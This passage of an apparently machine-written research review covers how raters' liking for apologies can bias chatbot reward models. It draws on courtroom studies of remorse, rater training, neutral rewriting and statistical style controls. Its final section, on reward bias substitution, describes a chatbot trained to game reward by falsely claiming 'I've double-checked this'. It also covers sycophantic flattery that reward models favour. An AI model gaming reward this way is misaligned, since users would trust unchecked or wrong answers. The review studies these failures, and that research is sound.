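where $m$ is the number of comparisons per rater and $\rho_r$ is the correlation between one rater's choices. If one rater in nine always chooses the apology, $\rho_r$ is about 0.1. With 20 comparisons each, the multiplier is 2.9, so the experiment needs about 1,800 comparisons from 90 raters. With 100 each, it needs about 6,800 comparisons from 68 raters. No amount of extra work per rater would bring the number of raters below about 62, so recruiting more people is a better use of the budget than giving the same people more to do.

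The researchers should also decide in advance which raters to exclude. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. Exclusions could therefore easily create or hide a difference of 5.6 points.

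## Instructing and calibrating raters to set sympathy aside

If an experiment found that raters reward apologies, a developer's easiest response would be to tell raters not to. Courts already expect judges not to favour people they pity, and they tell jurors to keep sympathy out of the verdict. Experiments on judges, jurors and lawyers therefore give some idea of how much an instruction can achieve and how much depends on training.

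### When a defendant apologizes to a judge

*Contrition in the Courtroom* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2013) reports six experiments with 996 judges, who read invented cases at professional conferences. In each experiment, about half read a version in which the defendant or debtor apologized. The judges didn't know that the researchers were studying apologies. The table gives the average decisions, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

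| Case | Judge's decision | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man injured by a faulty saw | Fair settlement | $343,400 | $474,100 |
| Guest hurt at a barbecue | Fair settlement | $247,700 | $230,900 |
| Debtor who spent a new credit card on a holiday | Reluctance to cancel the debt (1 to 6) | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Speeding through road works | Fine | $173 | $246* |
| Threat to kill a judge | Prison sentence | 1.92 years | 1.53 years* |
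| Street robbery | Prison sentence | 33.4 months | 31.7 months* |

In the saw case, the head of the company says "I am terribly sorry that you were hurt" and accepts full responsibility. A nearly identical apology had led lay people who imagined being the injured person to demand less money. With the apology, the judges' average went up, although this could be due to chance.

These null results make a large effect unlikely but are weak evidence against a small one. Rachlinski and colleagues calculate that the debt experiment had a 74 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. By the same calculation, it had about an 18 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size used to plan the experiment on raters.

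Apologies shortened both prison sentences, by about a fifth for the threat and a twentieth for the robbery. Many jurisdictions tell judges to consider whether an offender accepts responsibility, and Canada does so by statute, so the shorter sentences don't necessarily mean the judges failed to set sympathy aside. In the saw and barbecue cases, by contrast, the defendants had already admitted liability and only the amount was in dispute. Judges may have given apologies weight where the rules allowed it and ignored them elsewhere. If so, a guideline that clearly states what counts could do much to help raters set sympathy aside.

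A related study suggests that the separation is less complete. In *Bankrupt Apologies*, Robbennolt and Lawless (2013) asked bankruptcy judges to approve or reject a married couple's repayment plan. With an apology, 41 percent approved it, and without one, 34 percent did, a difference that chance could explain. The apology did improve the judges' assessments of the couple. Robbennolt told the Illinois News Bureau that remorse may properly affect a prediction about whether debtors will keep up their payments. But apologies also influenced, at least indirectly, whether the judges considered certain expenses "reasonably necessary", an influence the law doesn't contemplate. This resembles a rater properly rewarding an apology under courtesy and then also raising the accuracy score.

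A firm default can limit the effect of an apology. In the robbery case, Minnesota's sentencing guidelines recommended 33 months, and most judges chose that figure. The apology affected those who departed from it. With an apology, 23 percent of judges went below 33 months and 14 percent went above, compared with 12 percent below and 23 percent above without one. A comparable default for raters would be a rule that two replies count as a tie if they differ only in an expression of regret.

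The speeding case suggests that raters could also make the opposite error and penalize an apology. When the driver said that she was very sorry, was entirely to blame and wouldn't do it again, the average fine rose by 42 percent. Rachlinski and colleagues suspect that judges in traffic courts have heard too many apologies to believe them. Their data give this explanation little support, because judges with more years on the bench did not respond differently to the apology. The same was true in the case of the threatened judge, where newly appointed judges reduced the sentence by 19 percent after an apology, compared with 25 percent for judges in Ohio and 27 percent for those in Canada. New judges have usually spent years in court as lawyers, so they aren't new to apologies. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that raters will stop responding to apologies just because they read so many.

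### When a judge feels for one side

Apologies are only one source of sympathy. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) tests whether judges' feelings about the people in a case affect how they read the law. It describes how Rachlinski, early in his legal career, appeared before a judge who asked only whether his client was an 80-year-old widow. She was, and the judge immediately ruled in her favour.

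In one experiment, 508 judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport had forged an identification document. Half of the judges were told he was a father who wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and the other half that he was a hired killer whom a drug cartel had sent to track down a thief. Neither story has any bearing on what counts as forgery, but 44 percent of the judges ruled against the father and 60 percent against the killer.

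Sympathy probably swayed the judges more easily because the law in the visa case was open to argument, so they could defend either answer. Wistrich and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can justify it to a neutral observer. By the same reasoning, a rater who likes an apology would struggle to justify calling $38 the right tip on $240, but could more easily decide that a vague report on a file conversion was "complete enough".

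A judgment influenced by sympathy can also affect later judgments. In an experiment by Holyoak and Simon that Wistrich and colleagues describe, people decided whether a message on a website was legally more like a newspaper article or a telephone call. They chose whichever comparison helped a likeable plaintiff or hurt an unpleasant one, then applied the same view to an unrelated case. A rater who stretches the meaning of "complete" for one reply that contains an apology might keep using that looser standard for replies without one.

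Maroney, in *Why Choose?*, accepts that liking and disliking can sway rulings that should rest on legal grounds alone, but calls the choice between emotion and reason a false one. This matters for raters too, because a rater who feels nothing for a user describing a miserable week may not notice that a reply is cold. It would be better to tell raters which scores their sympathy should not affect than to tell them to feel none.

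### Jurors, lay people and lawyers

The legal scholar Teneille Brown says that many rules of evidence require jurors to switch off their emotions, and argues that the strict division between emotion and reason behind these rules is factually wrong. US judges also commonly tell jurors not to let sympathy influence them.

The best-known experiments test a related instruction, to disregard evidence that the judge has ruled inadmissible. A 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues, covering 48 such studies with 8,474 participants, found that this evidence still affected verdicts after judges told jurors to ignore it, although jurors may comply better when the judge explains why. Rachlinski and colleagues report that some kinds of inadmissible evidence also influenced judges' decisions in their earlier experiments.

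Sympathy could be harder to disregard than evidence, because a juror can identify a piece of testimony more easily than the effect of a feeling. Raters can see an apology in a chatbot's reply, but they may not notice how it affects their judgment. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, students rated an instructor who acted either warm or cold, and most denied that their liking for him had affected their other ratings. A rater told to ignore an apology could likewise try to do so and wrongly believe they had succeeded.

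Training seems to change how people respond to an apology more than a rule alone does. *Apologies and Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2009) compares lay people with lawyers who read about the same collision between a cyclist and a pedestrian. The lay people imagined being the injured person, and the lawyers imagined representing that person. After a full apology, both groups thought the other party felt more regret, would take more care in future and had a better moral character. The lay people were also less angry, more sympathetic and more forgiving, but the lawyers' judgments on those points didn't change.

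The lawyers thus noted the information in the apology without becoming more sympathetic to the person who made it. Developers would want much the same from raters. Raters should recognize "The figure I gave was wrong" as a useful warning, but they should not rate the answer as more accurate because the chatbot also said sorry.

Robbennolt also varied whether the law allowed the injured person to use the apology as evidence. The rule had no consistent effect on lay people. Lawyers for the injured side, who knew how to use such evidence, set higher settlement targets after a full apology, but only when they could use it in court. This is only loosely comparable to instructing raters, because the rule was a fact about the case and not an instruction on how to judge it. The lawyers also differed from the lay people in more than training, because they were not in the role of the injured party.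 Raters aren't either, so they might have some of the lawyers' detachment without any training.

### What guidelines tell raters about tone

Written guidelines are the main way developers tell raters what counts. OpenAI published an early set in 2022 with its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and on most tasks truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This is a sensible way to settle close calls, but most people would prefer an apology from a customer assistant who had just got their bill wrong. The test therefore brings courtesy back into the judgment when an apology is most likely to change the result.

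Anthropic's early crowdworkers wrote their own requests and chose whichever of two replies they found more helpful, so they had even more freedom to reward a kind manner. Raters following the 2024 guidelines by Wang and colleagues had much less freedom, because they had to rank correctness above presentation and penalize irrelevant text.

Companies seldom publish the full instructions that their raters currently use. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, which it introduced in 2024 partly as guidance for raters. Since 2025, the document has included a rule against sycophancy. A rater who followed that rule would mark down "I'm so sorry, you're right, it's $32" when the correct tip was $36. But the rule gives no reason to prefer a plain correction to an apologetic one when both are accurate, so raters have to work out for themselves which one the developer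 wants.

When raters interpret "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues fault the question and recommend rewriting it. Asking for separate scores for content and tone would remove much of the ambiguity. Wording also affects AI judges, as it did when Bhattacharjee and colleagues told one to reward answers that validated the user's views.

Guidelines can create biases too. Lodoen and Orchard cite Parmar and colleagues' finding that instructions can influence annotators in ways that make a model look better than it is. If every good answer in a rater's guidelines began with an apology, the rater might learn to look for one.

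### Showing raters what the system can do

Raters receive guidelines on how to judge, but they also bring beliefs about the system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing people's beliefs about a self-driving car would change their preferences. A quick route along a cliff edge is a good choice if the car steers perfectly but a terrible one if it sometimes swerves, so a rater's preference should depend partly on how well they think the car drives.

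The researchers divided participants into three groups. One watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car saved time and the other left more room for error.

Participants who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (P = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen participant who had seen the crashes would have a more cautious average than one who had seen the safe car about 65 percent of the time.

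This shows that a short demonstration can shift preferences, but not which video did so, because neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 per group. It included only answers in which participants were extremely confident, although an apology would probably matter most when they were less certain.

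Raters may believe that a chatbot's apologetic replies are more likely to be right. The developer could correct this belief by showing them real replies with the errors marked. Suppose 70 percent of the chatbot's second attempts are correct, whether or not it apologizes. A rater who sees 20 apologetic replies and 20 plain ones, with 14 correct in each set, can see that the apologetic replies are no more accurate. The developer would have to sample the two kinds separately, because if the chatbot apologizes in 95 percent of its replies to complaints, a random sample of 20 would contain only about one plain reply.

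Dandekar and colleagues distinguish honest calibration from manipulation by whether the examples fairly represent what the system does. A developer who showed raters only apologies attached to wrong answers would teach them to distrust every apology, even one attached to a correct figure.

### Practice with shared examples

Employers have a similar problem when managers rate staff, and psychologists have tested ways to train those managers. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains each quality the managers will score and describes what poor, average and excellent performance look like. The managers then rate the same recorded or written examples. The trainer shows them the scores experts gave, explains the reasons for those scores, and discusses where the managers' scores differ. They repeat the exercise with new examples until everyone applies roughly the same standard.

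A 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most of four kinds of rater training, with an effect size of 0.83. A larger update by Roch and colleagues in 2012 put the effect at 0.50. If accuracy is normally distributed, an effect of 0.50 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69 percent of untrained ones. These studies mostly concern ratings of people at work, so the benefit for raters of AI answers may differ.

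"Accuracy" here means closeness to the experts' scores, so the training is only as good as those scores. If the experts rate an answer as more accurate because it sounds contrite, the training will teach other raters the same bias. For AI answers, the experts should work out the right answer before they read the reply.

A simpler approach is to warn raters about common errors, such as the halo effect or leniency, the habit of scoring everyone too highly. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence found that such training reduced the signs of both errors but also made ratings less accurate. Raters learn from these warnings what a suspicious set of scores looks like, not how to recognize good work. If an answer deserves 5 for content and 5 for tone, a rater trying to avoid the halo effect might give it 5 and 3, which makes the scores look more independent but gets the tone score wrong.

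A warning about apologies could fail in the same way. Suppose raters choose the apologetic reply 60 percent of the time when two replies are otherwise equal. If the warning makes them suspicious of apologies and they choose that reply only 40 percent of the time, the bias is just as large but in the opposite direction. The traffic judges' reaction suggests that this could happen.

### A training session for the apology effect

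A developer could combine an explicit rule, practice and a test. The rule might read:

*When you score content, ignore expressions of regret or sympathy, because this chatbot apologizes as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Give credit for any sentence that informs the user, such as "The figure I gave was wrong." Score regret and sympathy only under tone.*

The rule includes a reason because jurors may follow an instruction better when they know what it is for. The developer would have to check that the reason was true of the chatbot.

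Raters would then score practice replies from 1 to 5 and compare their scores with the experts'. Three examples show the kind of variety they need:

| Practice reply | Content | Tone | Trainer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry, that must have been awkward at the table. I used the wrong percentage. I've checked it this time, and the tip is $38." | 1 | 5 | The apology is considerate, but 15 percent of $240 is $36. Saying that it has checked doesn't make the figure right. |
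| "Eleven of the twelve files are done. The twelfth is damaged, and I left it as it was." | 5 | 3 | The trainer has opened the files and the report is accurate. It loses nothing for content by being plain. |
| "I'm sorry, that sounds like a miserable week. If you can manage only one thing today, ring the landlord and ask for more time." | 5 | 5 | The advice is practical and the sympathy suits the situation. A reply can deserve high scores for both. |

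The first example is the most important because it shows that a reply can apologize well and still be wrong. On its own, it could teach raters that an apology is a sign of a bad answer. The third example guards against that, and the second shows that a reply needn't be warm to be good. A full session would need many more examples, including an apologetic reply with the right figure and a blunt one with the wrong figure.

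To find out whether the session worked, the developer would need to test each rater before and after it. The tests could use matched pairs scattered among ordinary tasks, in which the apology is the only difference. Other pairs would set an apologetic wrong answer against a plain right one, and the reverse. This table shows invented results for three situations:

| | Before | After good training | After a warning that goes too far |
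|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers: chose the apologetic one | 62% | 51% | 38% |
| Only the wrong answer apologized: chose the right one | 80% | 91% | 92% |
| Only the right answer apologized: chose the right one | 90% | 91% | 80% |

Averaged over the two kinds of unequal pair, the training raises accuracy from 85 to 91 percent, while the warning raises it only to 86. The last row shows that warned raters have begun to reject right answers because they contain an apology. The developer would miss this by testing only pairs in which the apologetic answer is wrong, where the warning does slightly better than the training.

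A rater who chooses the apologetic reply in 26 of 40 equal pairs before training and 21 of 40 afterwards may not have improved, because a rater with no preference would choose it 26 or more times about 4 percent of the time. If the developer retrained only the raters who chose the apologetic reply most often, many of them would choose it less often on the second test even if the training were useless, because some of their first results were due to chance. The average change across 50 raters is much more reliable, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way if the training affects them all about equally.

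Some raters should take both tests without the training in between, so that the developer can tell the effect of training from that of practice. A third test a month later would show whether the effect lasted, since raters may drift back to their old standards once nobody is discussing their scores.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Developers often use agreement between raters as a check on quality, but agreement can't distinguish a shared bias from shared good judgment. Suppose each rater independently chooses the apologetic one of two equal replies with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability

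$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

A stronger shared bias toward the apology makes raters' agreement look better. When $p$ is 50 percent, they agree half of the time. At 55.6 percent, the win rate that corresponds to a small effect, they agree 50.6 percent of the time, a change nobody would notice. At 90 percent they agree 82 percent of the time, and if every rater always chose the apology, they would always agree.

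Selecting raters for agreement can strengthen a bias toward apologetic replies. Lodoen and Orchard report that OpenAI, for its early work, screened for raters who agreed with one another. Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equal, 60 of 100 applicants always choose the apologetic one and 40 always choose the plain one. The apologetic reply wins 60 percent of these comparisons. If a developer screened applicants on such pairs and rejected those who usually disagreed with the majority, only the 60 would remain, and the apologetic reply would win every time. The effect would be weaker in practice because real applicants are less extreme and screening tests include many kinds of question.

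Lodoen and Orchard also describe a project by Menick and colleagues that relied on raters who agreed closely with experts. Agreement with experts is a better test if the experts have worked out the correct answers, because experts who only read the same two replies and picked the one they liked may have the same bias as the raters.

Testing the reward model may not expose the problem either. Developers commonly set aside some preference labels and check how well the model predicts them. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, if those labels come from raters with the same bias, a reward model that has learned the bias will pass the test. It will even score better than one that hasn't learned it.

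Like repeated judgments by the same rater, labels from raters who work under the same conditions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and supply one label each. If labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide only as much evidence as about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less certain without biasing it the way a shared preference for apologies does. If people everywhere like to hear an apology, a developer who recruits from more companies and countries could reduce the uncertainty and still have the bias.

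Detecting a bias that raters share requires comparing their ratings with something other than raters' opinions. For accuracy, this can be a set of known correct answers. To test the effect of regret alone, raters can score a matched pair of replies that differ only in expressed regret, because the guidelines can specify in advance that both deserve the same score for content.

### A proposal to audit raters' states

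Training also assumes that raters will apply the standard as well in the afternoon as in the morning. In September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed an audit for signs that raters' judgments change under strain. They suggest that people who spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide may come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once and delay practical advice. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together.

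Their most direct prediction is that this preference grows as a rater reads more distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters' work could test this. Auditors could check those records for changes in preference during a working session, or for changes in several raters at the same time. If preferences remained stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and any change in the guidelines, that would count against the idea.

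For outsiders, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to examine chatbots' answers instead. The auditors would send a model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. They would collect at least five answers to each. One of their measures compares the number of validating statements in an answer, $V$, with the number that redirect the user towards advice or other help, $R$:

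$$\frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

An answer with three validating statements and one suggestion scores 2, and an answer with one validating statement and three suggestions scores 0.5. The authors predict high scores on distressing prompts and scores closer to 1 on neutral ones.

They plan to test these measures on three successive training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, but have published no results so far. Even a clear pattern in a model's answers wouldn't show that tired or distressed raters had caused it. The developer may have wanted a warmer chatbot, or the warmth may have come from other training data. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu, so its style could have passed to the model without any human rater's involvement.

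A developer with its own raters could test this more directly by placing matched pairs of answers, one with an apology and one without, at random points in each working session and comparing raters' choices early and late in the day. If the preference for apologies grew after distressing tasks but not after neutral ones, shorter sessions or a different mix of work might help more than adding to the guidelines.

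## Hiding tone from raters, or correcting for it afterwards

Developers who don't want to depend on raters' self-control can remove an apology before raters see it, or estimate its effect on raters' choices and subtract that effect afterwards. Both approaches can also remove something useful, most often the admission of error that comes with the apology.

### Rewriting answers before raters see them

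A developer can hide tone from raters by having an AI model rewrite both answers neutrally. Raters compare the rewritten answers, and the developer records their choice as a preference between the originals. The developer uses the originals because a reward model trained only on neutral text would have no apologies in its training data, so nobody could predict how it would score one.

Suppose a chatbot that has just repaired some code reports, "I'm sorry, I did not run the tests." The rewriter should delete the regret and keep "I did not run the tests", which the user needs to know before relying on the code. Asking for a neutral style doesn't guarantee this. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives two sets of rules for hiding whether a person or an AI model wrote a sentence in a peer review. One bans the first person, the passive voice and hedges such as "may". The stricter set allows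 only statements of fact, so a request for more experiments becomes "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper." These rules suit their purpose, but similar ones could damage a chatbot's report:

| Original | Good rewrite | Bad rewrite | What the bad rewrite loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I did not run the tests." | "I did not run the tests." | "Test results are absent." | Whether the chatbot ran the tests |
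| "I'm afraid the twelfth file may be damaged." | "The twelfth file may be damaged." | "The twelfth file is damaged." | The chatbot's uncertainty |

A safer instruction would be: *Delete expressions of regret and sympathy. Keep every statement about what the chatbot did, failed to do or doesn't know, and don't change how certain it is.* This instruction still wouldn't suit the reply to the user having a miserable week, because the rater should judge that reply's sympathy too.

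Changing an answer's tone seems to alter few of its facts. An appendix to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a check on 250 answers that an AI model had rewritten to sound scholarly or openly irritated ("How could this be any clearer?"). Six computer science graduate students compared the rewrites with the originals, with three students rating each pair on a scale where 3 meant equivalent. Factual consistency averaged 3.02, and the students judged that the rewrite had made it worse in only 2.1 percent of individual ratings. However, the model was adding tone to answers to exam-style questions. Removing regret from a report of failure is riskier, because the regret and the admission are often in the same sentence.

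If 2 percent of rewritten answers contained a new error, about 4 percent of pairs would have at least one. A rewriter that regularly deleted admissions would also add a new bias, so a developer should check admissions separately instead of relying on an average error rate.

Rewriting can also change other wording, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewritten versions in their test of flattery. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) introduced that method in *RATE*. They found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only one feature. They then added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and estimated how much an opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. Comparing originals with rewrites made an opening vowel appear to lower the score, because the rewrites had lost their typos. Comparing the first rewrites with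 rewrites of them gave an estimate close to zero.

If a developer rewrote only the apologetic answer, it might come back tidier than the other one, which could affect raters. Both answers should therefore go through the rewriter, even if only one contains an apology. The computing cost is small. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Having people check that the rewritten answers kept the admissions would cost far more.

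More thorough rewriting doesn't always reduce bias more. AI judges tend to prefer their own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced this preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it recovered when they neutralized the style more completely. They suggest that judges can recognize their own work at several levels of meaning. A human rater might likewise find "The figure I gave was wrong" apologetic even after the rewriter has removed "I'm so sorry". No published study appears to have tested whether neutral rewriting reduces the effect of apologies on human raters.

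### Scoring content and manner separately

Developers can ask raters to score correctness and manner separately, without editing the answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical, so they proposed a system that scores and ranks answers on each quality separately. It significantly improved AI judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations.

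That suggests a better form may not fix the problem. One possible reason is that a crowdworker who doesn't check a fact will miss the error however many boxes the form has. Another is the halo effect, which appeared in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment even though the students scored each quality separately.

The graduate students in Xu and colleagues' check also scored several qualities separately. They said the change of tone had worsened overall quality in 5.2 percent of ratings and factual consistency in 2.1 percent. Xu and colleagues think the raters were noticing style. Tone may therefore affect answers to a specific question about facts less than answers to a general question about quality, though the average scores differed by only 0.05 points.

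Giving raters the correct answer may help more. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared 480 statistical analyses with the correct interpretation of each dataset. The judge flagged analyses that reached a different conclusion, and separately flagged those that reached the right conclusion in unduly cheerful or alarming language. A human rater who is told that the tip should be $36 could likewise score the content before considering the apology.

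Using different people for the two scores stops a rater's opinion of the tone from affecting their own content score, but the person scoring content still reads the apology. A stronger design would show neutral rewrites to the content raters and the originals to the tone raters. To test whether a halo remains when content raters see the originals, the developer could show some of them the original of an answer and others its neutral version. If the original gets a higher content score although both contain the same facts, the halo remains. Separate scoring requires at least twice as many judgments, and the developer must still decide how to weigh the two scores.

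### Controlling for tone in the statistics

Chatbot Arena's researchers adjust for style after people have voted. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style terms to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\dots+\gamma_Sz_S)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots. (This β is unrelated to the one that limits change in training.) Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and its $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on the vote. For length, $z$ is the difference divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates every $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, and the adjusted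 ranking uses only the $\beta$ values.

Controlling for length and formatting pushed GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of 2024. On hard prompts, it moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third. Length mattered far more than formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar controls on another leaderboard, including one for how long an answer took to load.

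LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone. An AI model labelled the tone of each chatbot's responses on a five-step scale, from very negative to very positive. The last column converts each coefficient into the win rate between two otherwise equal answers when the feature increases by one unit on its normalized scale:

| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate |
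|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | 49.9% |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 50.7% |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | 48.9% |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 49.9% |

Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after this adjustment, while Claude 3.7 rose, but the tone coefficients are small. Without any adjustment, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Much of that advantage probably came from which chatbots wrote the positive answers, or from the answers' length, rather than their tone. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

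A developer could add a term for apologies to the same formula, $\gamma_{\text{apology}}(s_A-s_B)$, where $s$ is 1 if an answer expresses regret and 0 if it doesn't. This would be a small extension, since Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusals as a possible style feature. It needs no new ratings, only a reliable way to label apologies in the answers already rated.

The coefficient would be hard to interpret, however, because apologetic answers usually differ from plain ones in other ways too. Suppose that an apology adds 0.2 to an answer's score, that 40 percent of apologetic answers are refusals, and that a refusal lowers the score by 1. If plain answers never refuse, the regression will give the apology a coefficient of about $0.2-0.4\times1=-0.2$, and voters will appear to dislike apologies when they like them. If 40 percent of apologetic answers instead contained a useful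 admission worth 1 point, the coefficient would be about 0.6, and most of it would come from the admission rather than the apology.

Separate terms for refusals and admissions would help, but the apology term could still absorb differences in accuracy, because $\beta$ measures a chatbot's average strength, not whether a particular answer is right. For this kind of reason, both Arena posts warn that their results are observational. A positive apology coefficient is a reason to test matched pairs, where the cause is clear, before subtracting the coefficient from a reward.

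### Retraining or editing the reward model

Researchers can also correct the reward model itself. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues add examples to the reward model's training data in which the answer labeled worse has an unwanted feature. To make these, they take existing preference pairs in which neither answer has the feature and use GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer.

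They tested reward models before and after this training on five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with people's majority choice, all features | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Gap between models' and people's preference for the feature | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Disagreement about lists | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Disagreement about flattery | 40.6% | 44.4% |

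Disagreement about vague answers fell by 22.8 points and about jargon by 17.1, while scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The results for flattery got worse because the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the training made them choose those answers even less. A developer should therefore measure how a reward model treats apologies before trying to correct it.

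A reward model trained only on pairs in which the wrong answer contains an apology may learn to distrust every apology, like raters who practise only on apologetic wrong answers. To teach it to ignore apologies, the developer would need just as many pairs in which the right answer contains the apology. The same applies to *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, in which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) train AI judges on rejected answers with added biases, including emotional tone.

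*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by editing only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. It finds the direction in that representation that varies with a feature such as length or confidence, and reduces the weight the last layer gives it. Across five reward models, the average gain was 18 percentage points on a test built from Arena votes in which style conflicted with people's preferences. An edit for apologies would need examples that separate regret from admission; otherwise it would reduce the weight of both.

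A more transparent approach is to build the reward from a list of named behaviours. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, such as overstating certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI model scores each answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r=w_1s_1+w_2s_2+\dots+w_Ks_K$$

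The weights come from fitting this sum to an AI model's rankings of the answers. When Gemma 3 supplied the rankings, sycophancy received a positive weight even though the constitution discourages it. That error would be hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see it and replace the weight with a penalty. The chatbots they then trained were much less influenced by whether a user claimed to like or dislike a text.

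They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. For apologies, a developer could require a weight of zero or more for "reports a failure accurately" and zero or less for "apologizes when nothing went wrong". Regret after a real failure could have a weight of zero if courtesy shouldn't count.

A rubric can limit biases even when none of its items mention them. Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. A preference for apologies might be harder to keep out, because it could enter through a broad item such as considerate tone.

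### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

The most serious objection applies to all of these corrections to the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one feature from the reward leaves the chatbot under the same pressure to score well, so training can make it rely more on any other features that raise the score without improving the answer.

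They demonstrated this by training Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and a penalty for length. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and they ran each setting four times. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
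| How well its confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less factually accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the harm. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Part of the lost accuracy may have come directly from the shorter answers, but that wouldn't explain why the chatbot claimed to be more confident. Sycophancy did not change significantly. The experiment used one small model.

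An invented example shows how a correction for apologies could go the same way. Suppose a chatbot opens 20 percent of its replies to complaints with "I'm so sorry", 10 percent with "I've double-checked this", and the rest with neither. The apology adds 0.226 to the score, as in the earlier calculation, and the reassurance adds 0.2, whether or not any checking took place. With the training penalty β at 0.1, the same formula gives these shares:

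| Opening | Before training | After training | After training, with no credit for apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | 20% | 57% | 12% |
| "I've double-checked this" | 10% | 22% | 45% |
| Neither | 70% | 21% | 43% |

The correction removes most of the apologies, but false reassurance doubles. This could easily do more harm than good, because a claim to have checked a wrong figure gives people more reason to trust it than an apology does.

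Tests on the original preference data can't reveal that the chatbot will replace apologies with reassurance. They would correctly show that an apology no longer raises the score and that reassurance counts for as much as before. The substitution appears only in the replies the chatbot writes after training. If the chatbot had never used the reassuring opening, the same correction would have produced more plain replies instead, but the reward model's results on the original data would have been the same.

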